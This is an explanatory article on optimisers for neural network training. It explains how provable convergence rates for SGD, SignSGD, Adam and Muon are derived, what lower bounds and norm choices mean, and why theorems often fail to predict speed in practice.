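# How well provable convergence rates predict the training speed of neural network optimisers

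## Optimisers, gradient noise and two meanings of "faster"

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable weights, and training is the search for weights that make the function fit a collection of examples. The training loss is the network's error on each example, averaged over the collection. An optimiser is the rule that decides how the weights change at each step. Big training runs occupy clusters of processors for months, so a rule that reaches a given loss sooner saves a lot of money, and researchers keep proposing new ones. Their papers often contain both a theorem that the new rule converges faster than an older one and a plot in which its loss falls faster, but "faster" means something different in each.

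### Gradients, batches and noise

The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight. Each entry measures how steeply the loss rises when that weight increases slightly and the others stay fixed. A small enough step against the gradient lowers the loss.

Computing the exact gradient requires a pass over every training example before each weight update. Practitioners instead draw a random subset, called a batch, and average the gradients of its examples to get the stochastic gradient, which equals the true gradient plus noise. Averaging over four times as many examples halves the typical size of the noise but takes four times as much computation. The textbook *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (Ye, 2026) illustrates the tradeoff with a dataset that consists of ten copies of a smaller one. Its exact gradient takes ten times as much computation as the smaller dataset's and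 points in the same direction. Real data are less repetitive, but repetitive enough that noisy steps on small batches usually make more progress than exact steps for the same computation early in a run.

### Five update rules

Write w for the weights, g for the stochastic gradient and η for the learning rate, a positive number that sets the size of the steps. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the plainest rule:

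w ← w − ηg

SGD with momentum (SGDM) keeps a running average m of past gradients and steps along that instead:

m ← βm + (1 − β)g, then w ← w − ηm

The constant β is often 0.9, so the average covers roughly the last ten gradients. Noise that changes direction from batch to batch partly cancels in m, while a consistent slope remains.

SignSGD throws away the size of every entry and keeps only its sign (+1, −1, or 0 for an entry of exactly zero):

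w ← w − η sign(g)

Bernstein, Wang and colleagues (2018) studied *signSGD* partly because it reduces communication. When many machines share a training run, each can send one bit per weight instead of a 32-bit number.

With gradient g = (10, 0.1, 0.1) and learning rate η = 0.01, SGD changes the three weights by −0.1, −0.001 and −0.001, while SignSGD changes each by −0.01. Under SGD, the first weight moves a hundred times as far as each of the others, and raising η to speed up those two would move the first even further.

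Whether that is good or bad depends on where the 10 came from. If it is a true slope, SGD's larger step on the first weight is justified. If it is nearly all noise, the next batch may well give −10, and SGD will move the first weight back and forth by 0.1 a step while the other two move by only 0.001. Bernstein and colleagues use a case like this to explain how SignSGD could do better than SGD, since taking the sign limits the damage from a few very noisy entries. They also prove that the chance of a wrong sign is at most the standard deviation of the noise divided by the size of the true slope, a bound that is useful only when the slope is large relative to the noise. When the slope is tiny, the sign can be close to random, but SignSGD still takes a full step.

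Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced, keeps two running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square, and works on each entry separately:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g and v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η m̂ / (√v̂ + 10⁻⁸)

Here m̂ = m/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ = v/(1 − β₂ᵗ) at step t, which corrects for both averages starting at zero. The default settings are η = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. On the first step m̂ is g and √v̂ is the absolute value of g, so Adam moves all three weights of the example by almost exactly 0.001, as SignSGD would with that learning rate. Later steps differ, because an entry whose sign keeps flipping has a small m and a large v, so its weight barely moves. AdamW, the usual choice for language models, also shrinks every weight slightly at each step (weight decay).

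Muon, which dates from 2024, uses the fact that most weights of a network sit in matrices. Any matrix G is a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called a singular value; in symbols G = USVᵀ, with the singular values on the diagonal of S. The matrix sign of G is UVᵀ, which keeps the patterns and sets every nonzero strength to one. Muon applies this to a momentum matrix M:

M ← μM + G, then W ← W − η msign(M)

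If the gradient is a matrix with diagonal entries 10, 0.1 and 0.1 and zeros elsewhere, and there is no momentum yet, Muon's update is η times the identity matrix. Muon thus equalises singular values, as SignSGD equalises the magnitudes of individual entries. Computing singular values at every step would take too long, so the code approximates the matrix sign by applying a fifth-degree polynomial about five times, which moves the singular values towards one but not exactly to it. A network "trained with Muon" also uses a second optimiser. In *Muon optimizer*, the method's code repository, Jordan uses Muon only for the matrices inside the network and AdamW for the embeddings, the output layer and all scalar and vector weights.

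### Norms

A theorem about optimisers needs a norm, which is a way to measure the length of a gradient. Each of the common norms has a matrix counterpart that applies the same formula to the matrix's singular values.

| Norm | Recipe | (10, 0.1, 0.1) | (10, 10, 10) | Matrix counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | sum of absolute values | 10.2 | 30 | nuclear norm: sum of the singular values |
| ℓ2 | square root of the sum of squares | 10.001 | 17.3 | Frobenius norm: the same recipe on the singular values |
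| ℓ∞ | largest absolute value | 10 | 10 | operator norm: largest singular value |

The three norms nearly agree on the lopsided vector but differ on the even one, and the gap grows with the number of entries. For a hundred million equal entries, the ℓ1 norm is ten thousand times the ℓ2 norm. The choice of norm matters for optimisers because each update rule suits one norm. *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (Bernstein and Newhouse, 2024) shows which step of a fixed length gives the largest predicted drop in loss. The step goes against the gradient itself if its length is measured in the ℓ2 norm, against the gradient's sign in the ℓ∞ norm, and against its matrix sign in the operator norm.

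### What the theorems count

A stationary point is a place where the gradient is zero, such as the bottom of a valley, a hilltop or a mountain pass. An ε-stationary point is one where the norm of the gradient is at most some small target ε. Theorists would rather guarantee a low loss, but finding the lowest point of a neural network's non-convex loss is in general intractable and, as Bernstein and colleagues remark, the field usually settles for this weaker guarantee. Whether a point is ε-stationary also depends on the norm. With ε = 10.1, the gradient (10, 0.1, 0.1) meets the target in ℓ2, where its norm is about 10.001, but not in ℓ1, where its norm is 10.2.

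The unit of computation is the gradient evaluation, which is one stochastic gradient computed on one example. Tao, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *When and Why SignSGD Outperforms SGD*, write the total as N = BT, for T steps with B examples each, so a thousand steps with batches of 32 use 32,000 evaluations. This count leaves out the optimiser's own arithmetic and communication between machines.

Theorems state the cost up to a constant factor, using the symbols O, Ω and Θ. A method that needs O(ε⁻⁴) evaluations never needs more than C·ε⁻⁴, for some constant C, so a target ten times stricter raises this upper bound 10,000-fold. Ω(ε⁻⁴) is a lower bound, meaning that on some problem the method needs at least a constant times ε⁻⁴ evaluations. Θ(ε⁻⁴) means that both bounds hold, so the worst-case cost is known up to a constant factor. Papers often express the upper bound as a rate, in which the gradient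 norm after N evaluations is at most a constant times N^(−1/4).

Comparing two upper bounds, written with O, cannot establish that one method is faster than another. A large upper bound may reflect a slow method or merely a loose proof, and Bernstein and colleagues give this caveat about the SGD bound they use for comparison. Proving that A is faster than B requires an upper bound for A that lies below a lower bound for B.

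### The theorem and the training run

A theorem of that form means that A needs fewer gradient evaluations than B on the hardest problem in a class, which contains every loss function and noise pattern that satisfies the theorem's assumptions. Arjevani, Foster and colleagues (2019) proved in *Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization* that no method can beat SGD by more than a constant factor in the standard class, which uses the ℓ2 norm throughout. Under other assumptions, Tao, Yu and Zhang have proved that SignSGD is faster than SGD, and Tao, Yu and colleagues (2026) have proved the same for Muon in *When and Why Muon Wins*. An experiment instead shows that A reached a lower loss than B on a particular network and dataset after a particular budget.

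The theorem does not imply the experimental result because it compares the optimisers only on their worst cases. Suppose A never needs more than 1,000 evaluations on any problem in the class, while B needs 10,000 on at least one. A is provably faster, but on the network being trained A might take 900 evaluations and B 200, because B's worst case is a different problem. Ordinary problems are often much easier than the worst one, and *Optimization in Theory and Practice* (2025) therefore advises against choosing an algorithm by its complexity bound alone. Some proven gaps are also too large to be realistic predictions of training speed. Tao, Yu and Zhang find that SignSGD can need fewer evaluations than SGD by a factor of d, the number of weights, when only a few coordinates are noisy. For a network with a hundred million weights, that would be a hundred-million-fold speedup, and nobody has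 observed anything close to that.

Constants and finite budgets can also reverse a ranking. Ye compares exact-gradient descent with SGD on a bowl-shaped loss averaged over N examples. To come within ε of the minimum, exact-gradient descent needs on the order of N log(1/ε) per-example gradient evaluations and SGD needs on the order of 1/ε. Exact-gradient descent therefore needs fewer evaluations when ε is small enough, but with a million examples and the hidden constants set to one, ε must be below about 0.00000006. Training in practice stops before that point, so SGD is faster despite its worse rate.

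A convergence theorem typically bounds the average or smallest gradient norm over the whole run, whereas a practitioner keeps the last weights and looks at the loss, which can be high where the gradient is small. The analysed method may also differ from the one people run. Bernstein and colleagues' main theorem for SignSGD sets the batch size equal to the number of steps, so a run of 10,000 steps would need 10,000 examples per step, but their experiments used small batches. In the doctoral thesis *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning*, Shulgin (2026) argues that such differences are rarely harmless. In Muon's case, a cruder approximation of the matrix sign needs a smaller learning rate, which an analysis that assumes the exact matrix sign cannot show.

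Faster training on a network also doesn't imply a better provable rate. However large an optimiser's advantage on one network, it doesn't show how the optimiser will do on the hardest problem in the class. When Kingma and Ba introduced Adam, they proved a guarantee for convex (bowl-shaped) losses and stated that the analysis did not extend to non-convex ones. They then trained multi-layer networks, whose losses are non-convex, and found that Adam often beat the alternatives. These experiments gave people good reason to use Adam on networks, but the paper had no theorem that applied to them.

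Whether one optimiser beats another in experiments also depends on how speed is measured. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) lists four measures: fewer tokens of text to reach a given loss (sample efficiency), fewer arithmetic operations, less running time, or a larger usable batch. Jordan's repository claims that Muon improves sample efficiency by over 30% while adding under 3% to running time. Of the four measures, only sample efficiency resembles the count of gradient evaluations used in theory. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), a comparison of eleven optimisers, found that rankings often shifted during training, and *OmniOpt* (2026) adds that they can also change with model size, batch size and tuning effort.

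## How a convergence rate is proved and why SGD is optimal in the standard setting

Most convergence rates for neural network optimisers, including those for SignSGD and Muon, are proved with variations of one short argument. Ghadimi and Lan worked it out for SGD on non-convex losses in *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming* (2013), and later papers still compare new methods with their result.

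### The standard problem class

Write f(w) for the training loss at weights w and ∇f(w) for the true gradient there. The argument needs three assumptions, with every length measured in the ℓ2 norm, written ‖·‖:

- Smoothness: when the weights move by some distance, the gradient changes by at most L times that distance.
- Bounded start: the loss at the starting weights w₁ is at most Δ above the lowest value that f can take.
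- Bounded noise: the stochastic gradient g equals ∇f(w) on average, and the squared length of the noise, ‖g − ∇f(w)‖², averages at most σ².

These assumptions define the standard problem class. It allows any loss that does not bend too sharply and any noise distribution with the right mean and variance, including one that changes from point to point. A theorem about the class must hold for all of these cases, so its proof cannot rely on properties specific to neural networks.

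### From one step to a rate

Smoothness limits how far the loss can stray from a straight-line prediction. For any two points w and w′,

f(w′) ≤ f(w) + ⟨∇f(w), w′ − w⟩ + (L/2)‖w′ − w‖²

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. It gives the change that the slope at w predicts, and the term with L is the most that curvature can add. Theorists call this the descent inequality. An SGD step has w′ − w = −ηg, so at step t

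f(wₜ₊₁) ≤ f(wₜ) − η⟨∇f(wₜ), gₜ⟩ + (Lη²/2)‖gₜ‖²

Now average over the noise, writing E for the average. In the inner product the noise cancels, because gₜ equals the true gradient on average, and ‖∇f(wₜ)‖² remains. In the squared length it does not cancel, because a random kick makes the step longer on average whatever its direction. The average of ‖gₜ‖² is therefore as much as ‖∇f(wₜ)‖² + σ², which gives

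E f(wₜ₊₁) ≤ E f(wₜ) − (η − Lη²/2) E‖∇f(wₜ)‖² + Lη²σ²/2

On average, the gradient part of an SGD step with step size η lowers the loss by an amount roughly proportional to η, while noise raises it by an amount roughly proportional to η². A small enough step therefore lowers the loss on average, as long as the gradient is not zero.

If η is at most 1/L, the bracket is at least η/2. Put the gradient on the left-hand side and add up the inequalities for all T steps. Every intermediate loss then appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign and drops out. What remains is the starting loss minus the final loss, which is at most Δ. Dividing by ηT/2 gives

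(1/T) Σ E‖∇f(wₜ)‖² ≤ 2Δ/(ηT) + Lησ²

The left-hand side is the average squared gradient over the run. On the right, the distance term 2Δ/(ηT) shrinks as the learning rate grows, and the noise term Lησ² grows with it. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at η = √(2Δ/(LTσ²)), and it then comes to √(8LΔσ²/T). For an ε-stationary point this should be at most ε², which requires

T = 8LΔσ²/ε⁴

Ghadimi and Lan use ε to bound the squared gradient norm, so the ε⁻² in their paper corresponds to ε⁻⁴ here. Their bound also has a term 2LΔ/T, which is negligible when noise dominates.

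With L = 100, Δ = 10, σ² = 1 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 80 million steps at a learning rate of 0.00005. Halving ε to 0.05 multiplies the number of steps by 16, to 1.28 billion. The squared gradient must then be four times smaller, so the learning rate must be four times smaller to reduce the noise term enough. The distance term must also fall by a factor of four, which takes 16 times as many steps at the lower learning rate. Without noise, η could stay at 1/L, and reaching ε = 0.1 would take 2LΔ/ε² = 200,000 steps.

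These figures assume one example per step. A batch of B examples divides σ² by B, so the run takes 1/B as many steps, with B gradient evaluations each. In the example, the total therefore stays at 80 million gradient evaluations up to a batch of 200, where η reaches its maximum of 1/L. Beyond that, the bound on the total rises.

### What the guarantee covers

The theorem bounds the average squared gradient over the run, so the gradient must be small at some step, but the bound does not show which one. Finding that step would mean estimating the true gradient at every step. Ghadimi and Lan avoid this by picking one of the T sets of weights at random, and their guarantee applies to the set picked.

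People who train networks keep the last weights instead. Drori and Shamir (2019), in *The Complexity of Finding Stationary Points with Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proved that no bound that ignores the number of weights can hold for the last weights, or for any fixed average of the weights visited. Their example without noise has a single weight. The loss is flat to the left of −1, climbs smoothly, and is flat again to the right of 1. A run that starts far to the left or far to the right stays there, because the slope is zero. The end point depends continuously on the starting point, so for any number of steps, some start ends exactly in the middle of the climb, where the slope is 1. With noise, they put the climb in one direction out of a great many, so that the noise barely affects it. Such starts are rare, but a worst-case theorem has to allow for them.

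The theorem also does not guarantee a low loss. The gradient can be small on a high plateau, and the inequality for a single step allows noise to raise the expected loss by Lη²σ²/2. Over T steps at the best learning rate, these increases add up to Δ. In the example, the proof does not rule out a run that starts 10 above the lowest loss and finishes 20 above it. The theorem does not cover accuracy on new examples, because f is the training loss.

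The bound is also of little use for the early part of a run. After 1,000 steps at the learning rate suited to 80 million steps, it limits the average squared gradient norm to about 400, which corresponds to a norm of about 20, when the target is 0.1. With η = 0.01, which suits a run of 1,000 steps, the limit is 3, or a norm of about 1.7. The real gradient may be far smaller in both cases, but the theorem can't show whether it is.

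Choosing the best learning rate also requires knowing L, Δ and σ². Ghadimi and Lan concede that the starting gap is rarely known exactly and that L has to be estimated, usually from stochastic gradients at a few trial points. A learning rate ten times too large or too small raises the bound on the squared gradient about fivefold, which takes about 25 times as many steps to offset. Practitioners instead try several learning rates and keep the best run, but the step count doesn't include the other runs.

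The factor of 8 in the formula comes partly from a loose step in the proof, which replaced η − Lη²/2 by η/2 even though the original expression is almost equal to η when η is far below 1/L. Keeping that expression lowers the bound for the same algorithm to 2LΔσ²/ε⁴ steps, or 20 million in the example. Drori and Shamir use this version.

### A loss on which SGD is slow

A lower bound shows how far such improvements could go. To prove one for SGD, Drori and Shamir build a loss that has a constant slope G along the first weight and depends on one extra weight for each step. Along each extra weight, the loss has a small dip at zero, rises by Lη²σ²/16 on either side and levels off before a distance of ησ. The noise at each step is +σ or −σ with equal probability and affects only an extra weight that no earlier step has changed.

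Each SGD step then moves the iterate down the slope, which lowers the loss by ηG², while the noise moves it out of a dip and onto the level ground next to the dip, which raises the loss by Lη²σ²/16. The loss is flat in the direction of the noise both at the bottom of the dip and on the level ground, so the true gradient has length G at the start and at every later step.

Whatever the learning rate, the net gain per step is at most 4G⁴/(Lσ²). The slope can therefore last for T steps within the allowed drop Δ if G² is about (σ/2)√(LΔ/T). The slope must end eventually because f has a lowest value, but Drori and Shamir show how to level the function off without changing anything at the points SGD visits. For G to be as small as ε, T must be at least about LΔσ²/(4ε⁴), which is 2.5 million steps in the example.

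In the example, the worst case for SGD is therefore between 2.5 million and 20 million steps. The bounds differ by only a factor of eight because both come from balancing a gain proportional to η against a loss proportional to Lη²σ².

The function is contrived, and its dips depend on the learning rate, but SGD can be this slow on ordinary functions too. Drori and Shamir prove the same ε⁻⁴ dependence for a convex quadratic with Gaussian noise, under the usual learning-rate schedules, when the output is one of the weights SGD visits rather than an average of them. More complicated methods need only about ε⁻² on convex losses, so SGD is not optimal there. A lower bound for SGD alone cannot establish whether another method could beat it on the whole non-convex class.

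### Why no other method does better

Arjevani and colleagues proved a lower bound for every first-order method, one whose only information about the loss is its values and stochastic gradients. They constructed a hard function whose weights form a chain. The gradient with respect to each weight is zero until the previous weight has moved well away from zero, and the norm of the full gradient stays above 2ε until the method reaches the end of the chain. Under the limits L and Δ, the chain can have on the order of LΔ/ε² links.

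Without noise, a method could discover one new link per gradient. The noise makes each discovery rare. It leaves all entries of the gradient alone except the one that would reveal the next link. With probability 1 − p that entry comes back as zero, and with probability p it comes back 1/p times too large, so that it is right on average. The variance limit σ² allows p to be as small as a constant times ε²/σ². A method must therefore wait for about σ²/ε² gradients at each link, and the total cost is of order

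(LΔ/ε²) × (σ²/ε²) = LΔσ²/ε⁴

With the constants set to one, the example has 100,000 links and takes 100 attempts at each, or ten million evaluations. A batch of 100 would usually find the next link in one or two steps, but each step would require 100 evaluations.

When started from zero, SGD, momentum, Adam and SignSGD all leave a weight at zero until some gradient has had a nonzero entry for it, so none of them can skip a link in the chain. Other methods might skip links by guessing, so Arjevani and colleagues rotate the chain at random in a space with many more dimensions than links. A method then has almost no chance of moving far along the direction of an undiscovered link, and the same lower bound applies to every first-order method, including randomised ones.

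The upper bound for SGD and the lower bound for all methods are thus both of order LΔσ²/ε⁴, so SGD is minimax optimal in the standard class. If the gradient is measured in ℓ2, no other method, including SignSGD, Adam and Muon, can have a worst-case number of gradient evaluations that grows more slowly as ε shrinks or as L, Δ or σ² rises.

The theorem shows that SGD is optimal only up to a constant factor, and the constant in the proof is extremely loose. For methods that cannot skip links, the explicit lower bound is LΔσ²/ε⁴ divided by about 62 million, which in the example is less than one evaluation. The sharper upper bound for SGD is more than a hundred million times larger. The chain was not built to give good constants, and there is no reason to think that any method could exploit the whole gap. But the theorem does not rule out a method that trains twice as fast as SGD, and a practitioner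 would gladly change optimisers for that.

SGD's optimality also concerns the average over the noise and does not cover rare bad runs. *Why Adam Can Beat SGD* (Jin, Liang and Zou, 2026) studies how the number of gradient evaluations grows if a run may fail with probability at most δ. In the standard class, its bound for Adam is of order 1/(δε⁴), ignoring logarithms, while SGD can need as many as 1/(δ²ε⁴). At a failure rate of 1%, that is a hundredfold difference. Adam does better because an unusually large gradient also raises the running average that Adam divides by, which keeps the step moderate, whereas SGD takes the full step. The two methods therefore differ in their dependence on δ, but both bounds still scale as ε⁻⁴. The practical size of the gap is hard to judge because the hidden constants may depend on the number of weights, which appears as a factor in the central inequality of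 the proof.

Any larger worst-case advantage must come from structure that the standard class ignores, such as extra smoothness. Without noise, the best possible method needs on the order of ε⁻² gradient evaluations under the assumption on L alone. Zhou (2026) proved in *Sharp First-Order Lower Bounds for Higher-Order Smooth Nonconvex Optimization* that this falls to the order of ε^(−7/4) if the second derivatives also change at a limited rate. At ε = 0.01, with constants set to one, that is a drop from 10,000 evaluations to about 3,200. With noise, methods that reduce variance reach ε⁻³ if the gradient noise also varies smoothly with the weights. *Provable Complexity Improvement of AdaGrad over SGD* (2024) proves a gain over SGD for AdaGrad, a forerunner of Adam that divides each entry by the accumulated size of its past gradients, but only with new assumptions and with the gradient measured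 in the ℓ1 norm.

### The rule for "provably faster"

One method is provably faster than another only if its upper bound is below the other's lower bound, and both bounds are for the same problem class and stationarity measure. The derivation above gives two upper bounds for SGD, 20 million and 80 million steps. If a paper presented these as bounds for two different methods, the first would look four times faster, even though both are the same algorithm. The lower bound of 2.5 million steps is below both upper bounds, so these bounds don't prove that either method is faster.

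A loose proof also made Adam look slower than a rival method. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Convergence of Adam under Non-uniform Smoothness*, found that an earlier proof for Adam without noise gave an upper bound of order Δ²/ε⁴ steps, worse than the known Δ/ε² for the rival. They then proved a bound of order Δ/ε² for a simplified Adam, with one step size shared by all weights. Tao and colleagues describe lower bounds as the standard tool for telling a real improvement from an artefact of the analysis.

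The strength of a lower bound depends on whether the hard problem is chosen before or after the learning rate. Suppose gradient descent runs without noise on two bowls, one with curvature 100 and the other with curvature 10. At a learning rate of 0.03, each step on the steeper bowl multiplies the distance from the bottom by −2, so the run diverges. Each step on the shallower bowl multiplies it by 0.7, so the run converges quickly. It is easy to prove that every learning rate fails on some problem, but this is of little use to a practitioner, who has one problem and picks a learning rate to suit it. A stronger and more useful lower bound shows that there is a single problem on which every learning rate fails.

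Wang and colleagues rejected an existing lower bound for gradient descent because its hard function was chosen after the learning rate. They proved new bounds that allow the competing optimiser's learning rate and momentum to be tuned on the hard function. *Provable Adaptivity of Adam under Non-uniform Smoothness* (2022) had already chosen the hard function before the learning rate for SGD. It also replaced the constant learning rate in the older bounds with a shrinking one, to match the schedule in its Adam theorem. Both papers use a class of functions whose curvature limit may grow with the gradient, so SGD's optimality in the standard class does not apply.

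The chain of Arjevani and colleagues passes this test because they fix the hard function, or its random rotation, before any method runs. The SGD lower bound of Jin and colleagues fails it, at least in its main form, because the hard example depends on the step size. Their hundredfold difference is therefore between Adam and SGD with a learning rate that has not been tuned to the problem.

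## How the choice of norm decides the ranking of SignSGD and SGD

SGD is optimal for a class of problems in which steps, gradients and noise are measured in the ℓ2 norm, which suits its update. SignSGD moves every weight by the same amount, so its steps are short in the ℓ∞ norm and long in ℓ2. With a million weights and a learning rate of 0.001, the largest entry of a step is 0.001, but the step's ℓ2 length is 1. A suitable analysis of SignSGD therefore uses a curvature bound in the ℓ∞ norm and the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, and the ranking of the two optimisers can change under those norms.

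### The SignSGD inequality

Suppose the loss satisfies the descent inequality with the ℓ∞ norm in its last term:

f(w′) ≤ f(w) + ⟨∇f(w), w′ − w⟩ + (L∞/2)‖w′ − w‖∞²

The constant L∞ replaces the ℓ2 constant L, which is written L2 from here on. A SignSGD step has w′ − w = −η sign(g), so the last term is L∞η²/2, however large the gradient is. The inner product of the true gradient with sign(g) equals the ℓ1 norm of the true gradient minus twice the total size of the entries whose sign differs from that of g, because those entries are subtracted instead of added.

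Let σᵢ be the standard deviation of the noise in entry i for one example, so that a batch of B examples has noise σᵢ/√B. The chance of a wrong sign is at most this noise divided by the size of the true slope. A wrong sign costs twice the size of the slope, so the size cancels, and each entry loses at most 2σᵢ/√B on average, whether its slope is steep or shallow. Writing ‖σ‖₁ for the sum of all the σᵢ gives

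E f(wₜ₊₁) ≤ E f(wₜ) − η E‖∇f(wₜ)‖₁ + 2η‖σ‖₁/√B + L∞η²/2

Adding up T steps and dividing by ηT, as in the proof for SGD, leads to

(1/T) Σ E‖∇f(wₜ)‖₁ ≤ Δ/(ηT) + L∞η/2 + 2‖σ‖₁/√B

With the best learning rate, the first two terms add up to √(2L∞Δ/T), which shrinks as the run gets longer. The third term contains neither η nor T. In SGD's bound the noise term is proportional to the learning rate, so a smaller learning rate reduces it. For SignSGD, the gain from the gradient and the loss from wrong signs are both proportional to η, so changing η doesn't change their ratio. Once the ℓ1 norm of the gradient has fallen to 2‖σ‖₁/√B, the inequality no longer guarantees any progress.

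This noise floor can be high. With 10,000 weights and noise of 0.01 in each entry, ‖σ‖₁ is 100, so the floor is 200 for single examples, 20 for batches of 100 and 2 for batches of 10,000. By comparison, a gradient with 0.001 in every entry has an ℓ1 norm of 10.

Bernstein and colleagues remove the floor by setting B = T. Both remaining terms then fall as 1/√T. Since the run uses N = T² gradient evaluations, the ℓ1 norm falls as N^(−1/4), the same power of N as in SGD's bound. Their theorem gives each weight its own curvature limit Lᵢ. In *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent*, Balles, Pedregosa and Le Roux (2020) showed that the proof uses only the sum of these limits, because a sign step moves all weights equally, and that the theorem still holds if L∞ replaces the sum. By the inequality, 8L∞Δ/ε² steps with batches of 16‖σ‖₁²/ε² are enough to reach a target ε in the ℓ1 norm, for a total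 of 128·L∞Δ‖σ‖₁²/ε⁴ evaluations. Tao and colleagues have since proved a lower bound that matches this total up to a constant.

### Losses on which SignSGD fails

*Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes* (Karimireddy, Rebjock and colleagues, 2019) gives examples in which SignSGD fails with small batches, so the floor is not just a product of a loose proof. The simplest example has one weight x between −1 and 1 and the loss x/4, which is lowest at −1. The stochastic gradient is +4 with probability 1/4 and −1 with probability 3/4. Its mean is 1 − 3/4 = 1/4, the true slope, so SGD with learning rate η lowers the loss by η/16 per step on average. The mean of its sign is 1/4 − 3/4 = −1/2, so however small η is, SignSGD moves x upwards by η/2 per step on average and raises the loss by η/8.

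The noise here has a standard deviation of about 2.2, so the floor for single examples is about 4.3, far above the slope of 0.25. Larger batches help, but not steadily. The average has the right sign 58% of the time with batches of three but only 47% of the time with batches of six, because a single +4 cannot outweigh five −1s. Voting on signs across machines does not help. Bernstein and colleagues pointed out that when the gradient is +50 in one case out of ten and −1 in the others, adding machines to the vote makes the wrong sign more likely.

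In a second example, the loss is smooth but SignSGD fails at every learning rate. The model has two weights and two training examples, and the loss is ⟨a₁, x⟩² + ⟨a₂, x⟩², with a₁ = (1.5, −0.5) and a₂ = (−0.5, 1.5). The minimum is at (0, 0). At the starting point, x = (1, 1), the true gradient points along (1, 1), so one step against its sign with the right learning rate would reach the minimum. But the gradient of either training example alone has the sign pattern (1, −1) or (−1, 1), so SignSGD with single examples only moves along the line x₁ + x₂ = 2, where the loss is never lower than at the start. Karimireddy and colleagues extend this result to any number of weights above one, for models in which each training example's gradient is a multiple of a fixed data vector and all these vectors have the same sign pattern, up to flipping every sign.

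*Stochastic Sign Descent Methods* (2019) proves that SignSGD converges without large batches if each component of the stochastic gradient has the correct sign with probability above one half. Both examples fail this condition. In the least-squares problem, the probability at (1, 1) is exactly one half for both weights, and in the one-weight problem it is one quarter.

### Three ways to remove the floor

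The first is to assume that the noise in each entry is symmetric with a single peak, as Gaussian noise is. By an inequality due to Gauss, the sign of a nonzero slope is then right more often than wrong. Bernstein and colleagues plotted the gradient noise for randomly chosen weights of two image classifiers and found it single-peaked and roughly symmetric, though their convergence theorem did not use this. Chen and Wang (2026) did use it in *Enhancing SignSGD*, with a constant batch size. In their analysis, an entry with slope gᵢ and batch noise sᵢ contributes at least a third of min(|gᵢ|, gᵢ²/sᵢ) to a step's progress. This minimum is the full size of the slope when the slope exceeds the noise, and a tenth of that size when the slope is a tenth of the noise. The sum of these minima, averaged over the run, falls as 1/√T with no floor.

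Chen and Wang also bound the ordinary ℓ1 norm, but this bound has a floor of ‖σ‖₁/√B. Under symmetric noise, the floor comes from a loose step in the proof, though they take it to be a real limitation of one-bit updates. If gᵢ²/sᵢ goes to zero for every entry while the noise stays bounded, every gᵢ goes to zero too, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns their first bound into one on the ℓ1 norm that falls as T^(−1/4).

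The second way is momentum. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Momentum Ensures Convergence of SIGNSGD under Weaker Assumptions*, proved that SignSGD converges without growing batches, symmetric noise or a limit on the size of stochastic gradients if it takes the sign of a momentum average. Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Better Convergence Guarantees for Sign-Based Momentum Methods*, simplified the central step. If a momentum entry mᵢ has the wrong sign, the true gradient entry lies on the other side of zero, so its size is at most its distance from mᵢ. The gradient entries whose signs m gets wrong therefore have a total size of at most ‖∇f(w) − m‖₁, and the proof only has to show that m tracks the true gradient.

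This requires the momentum average m to cover more gradients in longer runs. With the constants set to one, the theorem of Jiang and colleagues gives each new gradient a weight of T^(−1/2) and uses a learning rate of T^(−3/4). In a run of a million steps, m then averages over about a thousand gradients, while each weight moves by at most 0.03 in that time. The average therefore works like a batch of a thousand examples taken at nearly the same point, and *Rethinking SIGN Training* (2023) explains the effect of momentum this way. Under the theorem of Bernstein and colleagues, the same million gradient evaluations would be used for a thousand steps with batches of a thousand.

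The usual setting, β = 0.9, averages over only about ten gradients and has no such guarantee. Suppose the gradient in the one-weight problem is +1,001 with probability 0.001 and −1 otherwise, so its mean is +0.002. With β = 0.9, the momentum stays positive for 44 steps after each large gradient and then turns negative until the next one, so it is negative about 96% of the time. SignSGD with momentum therefore still drifts the wrong way. The theorems remain true, because they lengthen the average as T grows, but they apply to a different setting from the one practitioners use.

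The third way is error feedback, which Karimireddy and colleagues proposed along with their counterexamples. The method keeps a record e of the part of the SGD step that the sign has thrown away and adds it to the next step:

p ← ηg + e, then w ← w − s·sign(p), then e ← p − s·sign(p)

The scale s is the average absolute value of the entries of p. For g = (10, 0.1, 0.1), η = 0.01 and e = 0, SGD would subtract (0.1, 0.001, 0.001) from the weights. Here s is 0.034, so every weight decreases by 0.034 and e becomes (0.066, −0.033, −0.033). Compared with SGD, the first weight has moved too little and the other two too far. If the next gradient is the same, the last two entries of p are negative and those weights move back.

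The point w − e is updated exactly as in SGD, except that the stochastic gradients are taken at w. Since e stays small, SGD's guarantee in the ℓ2 norm also holds for this method, provided that the stochastic gradients have a bounded average squared length. Taking the sign affects only a term that falls as 1/T, faster than the main term, which falls as 1/√T.

Karimireddy and colleagues also trained an 18-layer image classifier on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs sorted into 100 classes. The table shows each method's test accuracy in per cent.

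| Batch size | SGDM | SignSGD | SignSGD with momentum | SignSGD with error feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 75.35 | 73.14 | 72.20 | 74.43 |
| 32 | 76.22 | 73.18 | 72.65 | 75.43 |
| 8 | 74.91 | 38.56 | 68.31 | 74.27 |

SignSGD collapses at batch size 8 and drops less with momentum, as the inequality would suggest. Some of the collapse may come from tuning, because the learning rates were chosen at batch size 128 and then reduced in proportion to the batch size.

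Error feedback also tests the idea that sign methods train quickly because they limit the damage from a few very noisy entries. Error feedback eventually passes on all of the noise, so it should remove this protection. On a toy problem with noise in a few entries, SignSGD with error feedback was as slow as SGD, while plain SignSGD was faster. On the image classifiers, however, SignSGD with error feedback reduced the training loss faster than SGDM did. Karimireddy and colleagues conclude that protection from noisy entries is probably an incomplete explanation, at least for these networks.

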